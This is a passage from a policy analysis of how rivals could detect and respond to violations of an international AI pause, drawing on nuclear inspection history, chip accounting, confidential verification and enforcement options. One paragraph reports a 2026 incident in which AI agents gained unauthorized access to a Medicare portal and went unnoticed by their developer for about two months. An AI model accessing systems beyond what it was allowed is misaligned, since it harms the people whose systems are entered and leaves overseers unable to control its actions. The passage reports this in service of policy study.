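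If each doubling of the time horizon cuts the human share of the work by 60 percent, a project that needs people for 20 percent of the work with one generation of permitted models would need them for 8 percent after one doubling and about 3 percent after two. An agreement that set its ceiling a year later could therefore give a violator models that need only a small fraction of the human work. This would especially help a covert project, which would have few trusted experts. The 60 percent figure is uncertain, and Tadepalli considers a range of about 30 to 73 percent. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks, so the human share would probably fall more slowly in practice.

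The breakout time a ceiling provides depends largely on how far it is below the point where AI can do research without people. A violator that starts well below this point needs human staff to reach it, and would progress at something closer to the slow pace in the middle column of the second table. After that, its own models can do the research. Plan A's ceiling eventually passes this point, after which only a shortage of chips would slow a violator down. Under a freeze at the August 2026 frontier, people would still do most of the work at a company like Anthropic. But the share of that work that Claude led rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, so agreeing on a ceiling even half a year later could remove much of the breakout time it was meant to provide.

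## How long rivals would need to notice a violation

Automated AI research might cut a covert project's breakout time from a decade or more to a few years, which would leave rivals much less time to notice it. How long they need depends partly on satellites, meters and inspectors, and at least as much on what governments do with evidence once they have it.

Detection lag has four stages. The violation first has to leave a trace, such as a new building, a jump in electricity use or a gap in a count of chips. Someone has to collect the trace by photographing the site, reading the meter or talking to an employee. An analyst has to recognize it as a sign of a violation, although most new buildings and missing chips have innocent explanations. Finally, a government has to confirm the finding to a standard its leaders will act on. If each stage begins when the one before it ends,

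detection lag = t_trace + t_collect + t_recognize + t_confirm

More satellites and sensors mainly shorten the second term, which is often not the longest.

### How an early trace can still give a long lag

Iran built its second enrichment plant, Fordow, in tunnels near the city of Qom. Brannan (2009), in *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date*, compared commercial satellite images and found no construction on June 10, 2006, but clear activity on June 17, 2007. A satellite had therefore photographed the work within about a year of its start. American, French and British intelligence agencies had known of the site for several years before they made it public, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But Inter Press Service reports that a senior American official conceded that US intelligence had not seen construction consistent with an enrichment plant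 until early 2009.

The three governments announced the plant on September 25, 2009. On this account, recognizing the plant took about 20 months from the June 2007 image, and confirming it took another six to eight months. More frequent photographs would probably not have helped much, because a tunnel entrance looks much the same whatever the tunnel is for.

The head of Iran's atomic energy organization, however, said the organization had taken over a military ammunition dump in 2008 and only then started building an enrichment plant there. If so, the lag was under two years and the earlier images showed something else. Part of the plant's history took far longer to come out. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2019), an American think tank, concludes that Fordow began as part of a nuclear weapons plan. As far as it can tell, neither Western intelligence nor the IAEA knew this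 until Israel seized Iran's nuclear archive in early 2018.

Rivals took about two years to notice Fordow, but that lag was tolerable because Iran needed even longer to finish the plant. When inspectors visited a month after the announcement, the plant was still under construction, though at an advanced stage, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009).

### How the IAEA sets its inspection intervals

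Inspectors visit declared nuclear sites on a schedule that the IAEA derived from something close to breakout time. The agency's 2001 safeguards glossary gives a conversion time for each type of nuclear material, which is how long a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. These estimates assume that the state has already built the necessary facilities, practiced the process and finished all the non-nuclear parts. The agency uses the conversion times to set a timeliness goal, its target for how soon to detect the sudden removal of a significant quantity of material.

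| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Their unirradiated compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in spent reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

An AI agreement could copy this approach and inspect most often where a violator would have the least left to do, but it should aim to detect violations early enough to leave time for a response. The agency holds that detection time should roughly match conversion time, which would reveal a violation just as the violator finished. For bomb-ready metal, its goal is one month, which is longer than the conversion time. Thomas Cochran objects in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that one month is too long to catch the conversion and too short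 for diplomacy. He argues that the state would have its bomb parts before the agency's staff could finish a report to its board, let alone before the board could report to the Security Council.

A pause agreement would have to subtract the other intervals first:

time between inspections ≤ breakout time − response time − t_recognize − t_confirm

If the response window is four months and analysts and governments need two of those months, inspectors have to visit at least every two months, and more often if they might miss something.

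If each inspection has a probability p of catching an ongoing violation, and inspections come at intervals of Δ, the average time until one succeeds is

Δ × (1/p − ½)

The half is there because a violation starts, on average, midway between two visits. The IAEA plans its accounting checks around detection probabilities of 90 percent ("high") or 20 percent ("low"). With monthly inspections, the average delay would be 18 days at 90 percent and four and a half months at 20 percent. At 20 percent, inspectors would need 14 visits to be 95 percent sure of catching the violation, which could take more than a year.

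The agency has also struggled to keep to its own schedule. In 2000 it fully met its timeliness goals for bomb-usable material at 85 percent of facilities and partly met them at another 7 percent, according to FDD (2017). Cochran says inspections were less frequent than the goals required because of tight budgets and resistance from member states. An AI inspectorate would probably face both problems.

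The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines detection time differently, as an estimate of the time available to detect a step toward a bomb. The agency now plans inspections around each state's circumstances, including its facilities and whether inspectors can visit at short notice. This approach is closer to what an AI agreement needs, because two states with the same ceiling could have very different breakout times if one had ten times as many chips.

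### The record for undeclared programs

Inspection schedules help only at sites that inspectors know about. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the monitoring systems for the main American-Soviet missile treaties and for nuclear tests have had no known major failures, though they also faced few serious attempts to cheat. The IAEA's system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, especially before the 1990s.

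| Program | Approximate start | First outside suspicion | Public confirmation | Start to confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons, after the 1972 ban | 1973 | By 1979–80 | 1992 | 19 years |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | 1982 | 1980s, but of a much smaller effort | 1991 | 9 years |
| Iran's Natanz plant | 2001 | By 2002 | February 2003 | 2 years |
| Iran's Fordow plant | 2006–07 | Several years before the announcement | September 2009 | 2 to 3 years |

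In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material at the Tuwaitha research center, while Iraqi scientists worked on undeclared enrichment in other buildings there. The full program came to light only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to accept much more intrusive inspections. An Iranian exile group publicly identified Iran's Natanz enrichment site in August 2002, and inspectors got in six months later.

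The Soviet biological weapons program shows the longest gap between a trace of a violation and its confirmation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. The United States raised its suspicions the next year, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to send to Sverdlovsk to test that explanation. Western governments learned how large the program was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

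These lags are probably shorter than the average for all secret programs, because the table can't include programs that nobody has discovered. If ten states started covert projects and rivals found only five, each after three years, the record would show an average lag of three years and omit the other five projects. The IAEA still has trouble ruling out undeclared nuclear material. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For another 92, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

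Intelligence agencies also tend to underestimate nuclear programs. Research described in Good Authority, a political science publication, found that since the 1960s they had underestimated these programs ten times as often as they had overestimated them. The famous overestimate of Iraq's program in 2003 was unusual. Agencies did worse on larger and more complex programs, and on those that also produced nuclear energy. AI development is also large and complex, and much of it is civilian, which gives some reason to expect similar errors.

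### Looking for hidden chips and new buildings

Nobody can prove that no secret project exists, so the National Academies, in a study of nuclear monitoring, tried to estimate the largest one that might go undetected. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) gives a similar estimate for AI. Public information links 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave on the order of a million chips untraced. That is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, and it is about twice the covert stock in the AI Futures Project's scenario.

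Chip accounting can limit how long missing chips go unnoticed without showing where they are or how they are being used. If inspectors counted once a year, someone could remove chips the day after a count and go unnoticed for nearly twelve months. Chips that a state held back before the agreement began would never cause a change between counts. Only comparing the counts with production and sales records could reveal them, and the first complete comparison would take a long time.

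Large clusters also need a lot of electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would need 13 megawatts, and the 500,000 in the AI Futures Project's scenario would need 650 megawatts. Newer chips do more computing per watt. A centrifuge plant able to make one bomb's worth of uranium a year needs less than 100 kilowatts and about 500 square meters of floor, according to an analysis that Cochran quotes. About 77 H100s would use 100 kilowatts. So a covert AI project on the scale considered here should be easier to notice than the nuclear plants in the table.

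A smaller data center would be much less conspicuous. A 2023 estimate counted about 500 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, so a site with 10,000 H100s would be one of hundreds of similar ones. Grid records would also miss a site that generated its own power. *How to Catch a GPU* judges that a facility with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but that nobody could rule out a hidden one with full confidence.

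A large new data center takes a year or more to build, so a satellite might photograph it well before anyone has trained a model there. If the construction doesn't itself break the agreement, rivals could start investigating before the violation began. They would still have to work out what the building was for, which analysts were slow to do at Fordow. Methods for finding underground construction may not be enough on their own to show that a site is a data center.

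A violator might also spread its work over many small clusters. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a MIRI researcher reports that the institute's draft agreement had handled this possibility poorly. The draft forbade such training, but each cluster could stay below the registration threshold of 16 H100s, and anyone inspectors found with one could deny wrongdoing. The researcher built a simulator to estimate how well a model would train over ordinary internet connections. MIRI then added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes per cluster to the limit on processing speed.

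By the simulator's estimate, the new limit forces a violator to use five times as many sites and nearly doubles its costs. The violator would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. MIRI expects monitors to find such a network through the initial count of chips, reports from insiders, or an inspection of one site that leads to the others. This seems plausible for a network of that size. But the simulator extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried, and MIRI doesn't estimate how many months discovery would take. If developers found ways to train well on far fewer sites, the network, which is the main source of evidence, would also shrink.

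### A change of use inside a lawful data center

Finding a data center is much easier than finding out what it is being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the second problem into parts. Monitors have to check that the owner has described its declared work truthfully, that this work complies with the rules, and that the same chips are not also doing undeclared work. They also have to check for undeclared clusters. A violator would exploit the weakest check. If monitors would find 95 percent of hidden clusters within a year but only 30 percent of undeclared work in known ones, a sensible violator would use a known cluster and have a 30 percent chance of being caught within that year.

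A new project in an existing data center may require no changes to the building, its cooling towers or its power lines. The same machines can serve customers during the day and train a forbidden model at night. Testing the products a company sells would not reveal a model it keeps to itself. So the first stage of detection, the appearance of a trace, may never occur outside the building.

Even inspectors inside data centers would have to cope with measurement error. Similarly, operators of plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel normally cannot account for 0.5 to 1 percent of what passes through. Cochran calculates that a state with a large commercial plant could remove a bomb's worth of plutonium in about a month without exceeding that margin. If China had 18 million H100-equivalents in declared data centers in 2029 and inspectors could account for 99 percent of their work, the remaining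 1 percent would amount to 180,000 H100-equivalents, enough to repeat the largest known training run of 2025 in under three months.

False alarms would also slow recognition. The IAEA usually designs its statistical tests so that no more than 5 percent of honest sites raise an alarm. If inspectors ran such a test every month on 500 data centers, they would get about 25 false alarms a month. If one of the data centers was violating the agreement and each test had a 90 percent chance of catching it, only about one alarm in 29 would be real. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation, then starting a focused investigation, and then demanding more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown. Each step takes time, and a violator could prolong it by cooperating slowly.

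An incident in 2026 suggests that even the owners of AI systems can be slow to notice what those systems do. In June, AI agents gained unauthorized access to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance program. Their developer did not learn of it until August, about two months later, even though no foreign government was restricting its access to its own systems. Collecting information evidently does not guarantee that anyone will recognize what it shows.

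However, this incident is weak evidence about detecting violations by states. Inspectors might do better than the developer did, because months of work on thousands of chips leave a much larger trace than a single unauthorized action, and because the developer had no inspectorate looking for treaty violations. But they might also do worse, because they could face a government determined to mislead them, which the developer did not. The incident does not show which of these differences would matter more.

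### What exists and what needs development

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use separate equipment in the data center, one with taps that copy the traffic between chips and the other with sensors that record measurements such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies.

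The table adds chip accounting and satellites to these methods. Its last column is inferred from how each method works, since these studies do not measure detection lag.

| Method | Readiness | Likely lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Partly possible now from production and sales records | Up to the time between counts |
| Satellite images and power data | Available now for large sites | Months or years, mostly for recognition |
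| Whistleblower programs and interviews | Could start with little preparation | Unpredictable |
| National intelligence | Available now, with AI-focused spying ready in under a year | Unpredictable, possibly years |
| Network taps and power sensors | Need development, then installation in data centers | Days to months, depending on how often inspectors check |
| Security features inside chips | Need unsolved technical problems fixed and perhaps new chips | Possibly hours if reporting is continuous |

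The methods with the shortest likely lags are the furthest from use. Versions of the chip features already exist, and the UK AI Security Institute used some in a pilot with Anthropic to run tests on AI without exposing confidential material. But Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could hack today's versions. They consider the external devices easier to add to existing data centers, but also possible to circumvent until researchers make substantial progress.

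In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude that states could not verify rules about data center computations today but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, for example that developers could train large models across many small data centers and that the rules would cover secret military and intelligence work. They rate whether states could detect an AI emergency in progress as only "maybe", even after five years.

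Five years is long compared with the breakout times in question. Governments that signed an agreement and began the work in 2027 would not have the full system until 2032. Until then, they would depend on methods that are better at finding new buildings than at noticing changes inside existing ones. They could instead shut down and seal some data centers, which would be cruder, but inspectors can check that a machine is off more easily than they can check what it is computing.

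### Why a small team leaves the least trace

Insiders can reveal any kind of violation, including those that instruments can't detect. Suppose each person who knows about a covert project has a 0.1 percent chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others. If n people know, the average wait for the first report is 1 / (0.001 × n) years.

| People who know | Chance of a report within a year | Average wait |
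|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 50 years |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 year |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 5 weeks |

The 0.1 percent is only an illustration, and the real rate could be far lower. The Soviet biological weapons program employed tens of thousands of people, yet about 15 years passed before a senior scientist defected. If 20,000 of them knew what they were working on, that is one defection in 300,000 person-years. At that rate, a project with 1,000 informed staff would stay secret for 300 years on average. Leaving the Soviet Union was very difficult, though, and many of the program's employees may not have known its purpose. MIRI's draft agreement would offer rewards and legal protection to people who report violations, which should raise the rate. But Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblowing as unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal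 they are.

Twenty researchers looking for more efficient training methods would leave very little evidence, and their results would fit on a small storage drive. Baker and colleagues describe six methods for detecting work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Below that scale, they expect power sensors to fail because the work's power use could fall within the margin of error, and interviews and whistleblower programs to be unreliable because so few people would know about the work. Chip features and network taps might still work, but only on chips that have them.

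Iran's enrichment program supports this distinction between research and construction. Its enrichment plants became public two or three years after construction started. But Iran later told the IAEA that its centrifuge research had begun in 1985, about 17 years before the exile group publicly identified the Natanz site.

How much such a team could achieve depends on whether useful AI research needs large experiments, and researchers have not settled that question. If it does, the team would have to move to thousands of chips and would leave more evidence. If it does not, rivals might not see anything until the team began to train a full-sized model with its new methods, and by then most of the breakout time could be over.

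### Inspecting without exposing secrets

Giving inspectors more access would shorten detection lag, but governments have reasons to refuse it. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the access that shows a state is complying can also expose its vulnerabilities to an adversary. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies their argument to AI. To check a training run, inspectors might need to know how many chips a data center has, how they connect, how busy they are and what they are computing. From this, inspectors could infer how quickly the state could mobilize computing power in a crisis, which facilities serve its military, and how its leading company trains models.

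The problem is worst where lawful and forbidden work share a site. Daley cites Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's contrast between missile silos and biotechnology. A silo is easy to see from above and has one purpose. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons. A large data center is as visible as a silo but, like a fermenter, has many uses.

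Daley expects better monitoring technology to make the problem worse in some ways. An analyst with good AI tools could combine innocuous compliance reports with satellite images, job advertisements and power data, and learn much more than the inspected state meant to reveal. The state would respond by releasing less. Its rivals would then be less certain that it was complying and would ask for more access, which would make the state more worried about spying.

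Researchers are trying to break this cycle with confidential verification, which would let inspectors check a claim without seeing the data behind it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable between a data center and the outside world. The device computes a hash of each piece of traffic, which is a short code that anyone with the original data can reproduce but nobody can practically turn back into that data. Inspectors keep the hashes, while the data stays with the operator.

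Later, the inspectors can pick some hashes and demand the matching data. The operator has to send it to a secure facility that both sides trust, where computers repeat the declared work and check that the results match. If the operator has altered the data, the hashes will differ. The operator can also check that everything sent to the inspectors is a hash. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Equipping hundreds of data centers and establishing the trusted facilities would take much longer.

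This design answers much of Coe and Vaynman's objection for declared data centers, provided the hardware works and inspectors can make sure that no cable bypasses the device. It does not help inspectors find undeclared sites. An inspector who suspects a hidden cluster on a military base still has to enter the base or rely on spies, and hashes make neither less intrusive. Daley also doubts that laboratory results will hold up against a determined state. He notes that recent work has measured and reduced leaks of information in six limited verification tasks, which is far from protecting an entire inspection system.

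Checking records afterwards also adds to the lag. If inspectors examined a sample of hashes each month and needed two weeks to repeat the work, they could take about six weeks to discover a violation, even if their first sample included it. That would be fast enough if breakout took two years, but not if it took two months. Daley points out that if a system reveals a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model, it provides "information, not a warning." He therefore wants chips that report during training and a quick procedure for demanding access.

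Even with better instruments, each government will have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither side had calculated its number from how many inspections that uncertainty required. The negotiators also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that would have required the inspections.

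## From evidence to an effective response

The American strategist Fred Iklé thought that governments debating a test ban worried too much about detecting violations and too little about what would happen next. In "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961), he argued that even near-certain detection will not deter a state that expects to evade or withstand the response.

The injured party has to believe the evidence, decide on a response, carry it out and wait for it to take effect. Belief ends the detection lag, and the remaining steps make up the response time:

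response time = t_decide + t_act + t_effect

A year earlier, Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, had considered four consequences a violator might face: world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recounts what Iklé expected of each. World opinion would do little, because people forget quickly. Sanctions might restrain a cautious violator but would be hard to sustain, since the injured government might not want to endanger other policies over a violation it could no longer prevent. Military measures that only restored the situation without the agreement would deter weakly, because a cheater could gain if it wasn't caught and would end up no worse off if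 it was. Iklé summed this up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He therefore wanted the injured party to be visibly ready to go further, even if that meant higher military spending and a more intense arms race.

The historical record mostly supports his pessimism. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) examines Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, a radar that the Soviet Union built illegally at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspections after 1991, and North Korea's nuclear program. Only the radar dispute ended peacefully, after the United States had spent more than six years demanding that the radar be dismantled and a new government had taken over in Moscow. The Soviets had expected the Americans to find the radar and had assumed the response would be tolerable. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that studying four violations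 leaves out cases in which an agreement deterred one. The four cases are better evidence that a response can take years even when the facts are fairly clear.

In three of the four cases, the violator generally cared more about cheating than the other parties did about stopping it. Britain and France were tired of enforcing Versailles by 1927. This imbalance might be less of a problem between the United States and China if each thought the other was close to a decisive capability. Other countries might be harder to recruit to help with enforcement. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's, because those violations did not threaten them.

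### The START standard of 1989

Governments don't need to catch every violation, provided that the ones they miss don't matter much. American officials considered this in June 1989, before resuming the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) with the Soviet Union. A staff paper attached to *Meeting with the National Security Council* (Scowcroft, 1989), a memorandum from President Bush's national security adviser, said the existing American standard required detecting virtually any cheating on certain missile limits. Some of the proposed limits could not meet that standard, no matter how much the United States spent or how intrusive the inspections were.

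The paper offered an alternative with separate tests for detection, military significance and time to respond. The United States would have to be able to detect cheating large enough to give the Soviets an important military advantage, early enough to develop an effective response. The staff expected military significance to be the hardest to define. They also worried that the Soviets or Congress might think the government was prepared to condone some cheating.

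The significance of a violation depends on the size of the permitted forces. In their example, 500 hidden weapons probably don't matter if each side has 10,000, but they could matter a great deal if each side has 1,000. The same is true of chips. The AI Futures Project's covert stock of 500,000 H100-equivalents is only 0.5 percent of the 100 million that lawful developers use in its scenario for 2029. If a stricter agreement left just a million in use, the hidden stock would be half as large as the lawful one. A strict pause therefore needs better detection to provide the same security, unless it also slows the covert project.

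The alternative resembles a test that the United States has applied to other treaties. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the test is whether the United States could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. The CIA's deputy director used this reasoning to defend the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*. The Soviets might hide some missiles, he said, but they could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain the bases without the United States noticing, so the missiles would have little military value. This argument is weaker for AI because a violator can test a secret model on the same hidden chips that trained it, so rivals might have no further chance to notice before the violator uses the model.

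### Restoring UN sanctions on Iran

The negotiators of the Iran deal planned one response in detail, with a deadline for each step. A party that thought Iran had broken the deal could start a procedure, usually called snapback, that restored the UN sanctions the deal had lifted.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| A commission of the deal's parties considers the complaint | 15 days |
| Foreign ministers, an advisory board of three, or both consider it | 15 days |
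| The commission considers the board's opinion | 5 days |
| The Security Council votes on whether to continue sanctions relief | 30 days |

The procedure took 65 days unless the parties agreed to extend it. Its most unusual feature was the final vote, in which the Council had to pass a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If the resolution failed, the old sanctions returned automatically. Permanent members can normally veto new sanctions, so Russia or China could have protected Iran from those, but a veto of this resolution could only help to restore the old ones.

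Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on August 28, 2025. A resolution to continue sanctions relief failed on September 19, and a Russian and Chinese attempt to extend it by six months failed a week later. The sanctions returned on schedule at the end of September 27, GMT.

But Iran had first exceeded the deal's limits in mid-2019, so more than six years passed between the violation and the sanctions. The three European governments opened the dispute procedure in January 2020, then held back for years, hoping for a negotiated solution. The United States tried to restore the sanctions itself in August 2020, but most of the Council held that it had lost the right to do so by leaving the deal. The deadlines limited only how long the procedure would take once a government chose to use it. They also suited the original breakout time of a year, but by May 2025 breakout time was probably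 under a week, and even the 30-day vote was far too slow to stop a dash.

There is little sign that the sanctions improved the nuclear situation in Iran. Enrichment had apparently already stopped because of the June bombing. Russia and China refused to recognize the sanctions, and Iran responded to them by ending the Cairo agreement on inspections. The threat of sanctions may have given Iran some reason to negotiate before September 2025, but imposing them did not remove any known nuclear material or restore inspectors' access to the bombed plants.

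### How soon other responses would work

The parties to an AI pause would have faster options than sanctions, but most would be more dangerous or less complete. Export controls are the only one of these measures known to have been used against a state's AI program, so the times in the table are rough judgments based partly on the case of Iran.

| Response | Likely time to take effect | What the violator would still have |
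|---|---|---|
| Air or missile strikes | Days to weeks | Copies of its weights, most of its researchers and any undiscovered sites |
| Disabling data centers by cyberattack | Hours with access prepared beforehand, otherwise months or longer | Any chips and backups that survive |
| Cutting chip supply | Days to stop legal sales, months or years to slow the work much | The chips it already has |
| Resuming development | Weeks or months to restart, perhaps years to catch up | Everything |
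| Sanctions | Weeks or months to impose, years to change policy, if they do | Everything, at a higher cost |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would respond to violations with export controls, sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of the violator's development. It would initially put a council of just the United States and China in charge, partly so that the agreement could adapt quickly. That should help when a third country cheats, but if the United States or China cheats, the other would probably have to act without the council.

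A chip embargo delays a breakout more if it starts early. In Gan's model, where compute doubles every six months, a breakout that would have taken 12 months would take 17 if all new supply stopped on the first day, but 13 if supply stopped after six months. A real embargo would gain less time, because China makes some chips and has obtained others through smugglers. An embargo would be more effective against a slow covert project that had to replace worn-out chips.

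Destroying chips would work faster, but destroying only some of them might not gain much time either. If a violator with six months of work left lost half its chips, the remaining work would take eight and a half months under Gan's rule, or about ten under the AI Futures Project's steeper estimate. If it lost nine-tenths of its chips, the work would take 19 months under Gan's rule or three years under the steeper estimate. To gain much time, an attacker would therefore have to find most of the violator's data centers, and the violator could buy replacement chips while its researchers continued with whatever survived.

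As the strikes on Iran showed, an attack may gain only months and can end inspections. Katzke and Futerman consider why a state might attack an AI program anyway. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power's ability to retaliate, that power might attack a rival's data centers and chip factories, and would have to act before the superintelligence existed. Its leaders might expect to contain a limited attack with conventional or cyber weapons. That expectation would make an attack more likely, and if it were wrong, the attack could lead to a much larger war.

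### When resuming development is enough

A government could resume its own AI development without attacking anyone or persuading other countries to join in. This is a restorative measure in Iklé's terms, and it works only if the government can still catch up.

Suppose a violator needs 24 months to reach a decisive capability. Its rival acts on evidence after 10 months and takes three more to reassemble its teams and reconfigure its data centers. The violator then has 11 months of work left, and the rival has 24. If they work at the same speed, the rival stays 13 months behind. To reach the capability at the same time as the violator, the rival would have to work 2.2 times as fast. If the rival had acted on evidence after three months instead, it would need to work only a third faster than the violator.

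Resuming should therefore work much better against a covert project than against an overt breakout by an equal. A rival with a leading lab's chips could do in about a year what might take a project with 1.5 million hidden chips six years. In an overt breakout, the violator might have as many chips as its rival and a head start. A country that was ahead when the pause began would have some margin, but perhaps not much. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

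A violator might doubt a threat to resume development if it comes from a government that signed because it feared losing control of superintelligence, since that government would be restarting the race it considered so dangerous. The threat is more credible from a government that mainly fears falling behind, or from one that could resume up to a higher but still limited ceiling.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

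Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a faster and more threatening response in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, with methods ranging from cyberattacks to missile strikes. The prospect of sabotage should deter states from trying.

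AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) explains the argument behind MAIM. A monopoly on superintelligence would probably let its owner dominate other countries, so each major power will watch its rivals and act before one of them obtains one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect this standoff to arise naturally, but think governments must keep it stable by communicating with one another, preparing means of sabotage, and building data centers far from cities so that an attack would not kill civilians.

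Sabotage solves Iklé's problem with restorative measures, because a violator caught by its rivals would lose its project and end up worse off. It also doesn't require the rivals to catch up. But they have to know when to attack, and the AI Frontiers article argues that they may not. Chips and data centers are visible but may be a poor guide to how close a project is to superintelligence. DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 surprised senior American officials, partly because better algorithms had let the Chinese company use much less computing infrastructure than American developers. Progress might also come in bursts too fast for spies to follow, and be spread over many laboratories. Spying could also raise tensions, because what spies learn about a rival's progress could help their own country build superintelligence.

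Uncertainty could make a first strike tempting. A government that suspected its rival was close to breakout could wait for better evidence and risk being too late, or attack and risk war over an innocent project. Waiting would look worse if it also believed the rival was about to attack, and the rival could reason the same way.

*Superintelligence Strategy* already contained partial replies. It calls for ways to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody attacks a data center that only serves customers. It says spying and sabotage should be relatively easy, and suggests that AI-assisted verification could help in the far future, when development needs less computing power or less centralization. The AI Frontiers article argues that this is insufficient, because the verification tools do not exist yet and governments might not distinguish the projects correctly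 in time.

The reply about spying is fairly convincing for a large company with weak security, but much less so for twenty trusted researchers in a guarded building. An agreement to pause would make MAIM somewhat easier to operate, because a large training run would itself be a violation, and inspectors could confirm it. Without an agreement, such a run is normal business, and spies have to judge whether it is close to superintelligence. Sabotage therefore seems more useful for enforcing an agreement than for replacing one.

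### The cost of false alarms

A rival collecting chips for a secret project looks much like one collecting them for a national cloud service. A government that acts on weak evidence shortens its detection lag but more often accuses an innocent state.

Suppose a government reviews the evidence about a rival once a year, and there is a 5 percent chance at each review that the rival is running a covert project. The government can choose a low or high threshold for raising an alarm. The table shows invented error rates and their consequences.

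| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a review catches a real violation | 90% | 50% |
| Chance that it accuses an honest state | 20% | 1% |
| Average detection lag | 7 months | 18 months |
| Share of alarms that are real | 19% | 72% |
| Chance that an honest state goes ten years without an alarm | 11% | 90% |

Of a thousand such reviews, 50 would take place during a violation. The low threshold would raise an alarm in 45 of those, but it would also raise 190 false alarms. It would save 11 months, which could be the whole response window. But an agreement that collapsed at the first alarm would very probably collapse within ten years even if the rival never cheated.

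How sure a government should be depends on what it plans to do. Let P be the probability that an alarm is real, F the harm from responding to a false alarm, and M the harm from ignoring a real violation. If the response works, it is worth making when

P > F / (F + M)

If ignoring a violation is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the government should respond whenever P is above 10 percent. An alarm with a 19 percent chance of being real would justify demanding an inspection, which does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. If the response were an attack on a nuclear power, acting on a false alarm might be as harmful as ignoring a violation, so P would have to be above 50 percent.

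A government can therefore use a low threshold for inspections and a higher one for anything destructive. Suppose it follows every low-threshold alarm with an inspection that takes a month, confirms 90 percent of real violations and wrongly confirms 5 percent of false alarms. Then 81 percent of confirmed alarms would be real, and the average lag would be about ten months. Honest states would face no more confirmed false alarms than under the high threshold, and the government would learn of violations eight months sooner. But this works only if the inspection gives independent evidence and the accused state allows it. If the state refused, the government would have a stronger suspicion but no proof.

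If other countries' help mattered, they would also have to believe the evidence. In the 1980s, according to Roberts, the Reagan administration accused the Soviets and forces they backed of chemical and biological attacks in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but many allies did not believe these "Yellow Rain" charges. The Clinton administration later bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan and apparently could not persuade critics that the plant was involved in weapons work. Both episodes weakened trust in American evidence. Roberts adds that some governments must find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to help punish the violator, so even a sound case might not win their support.

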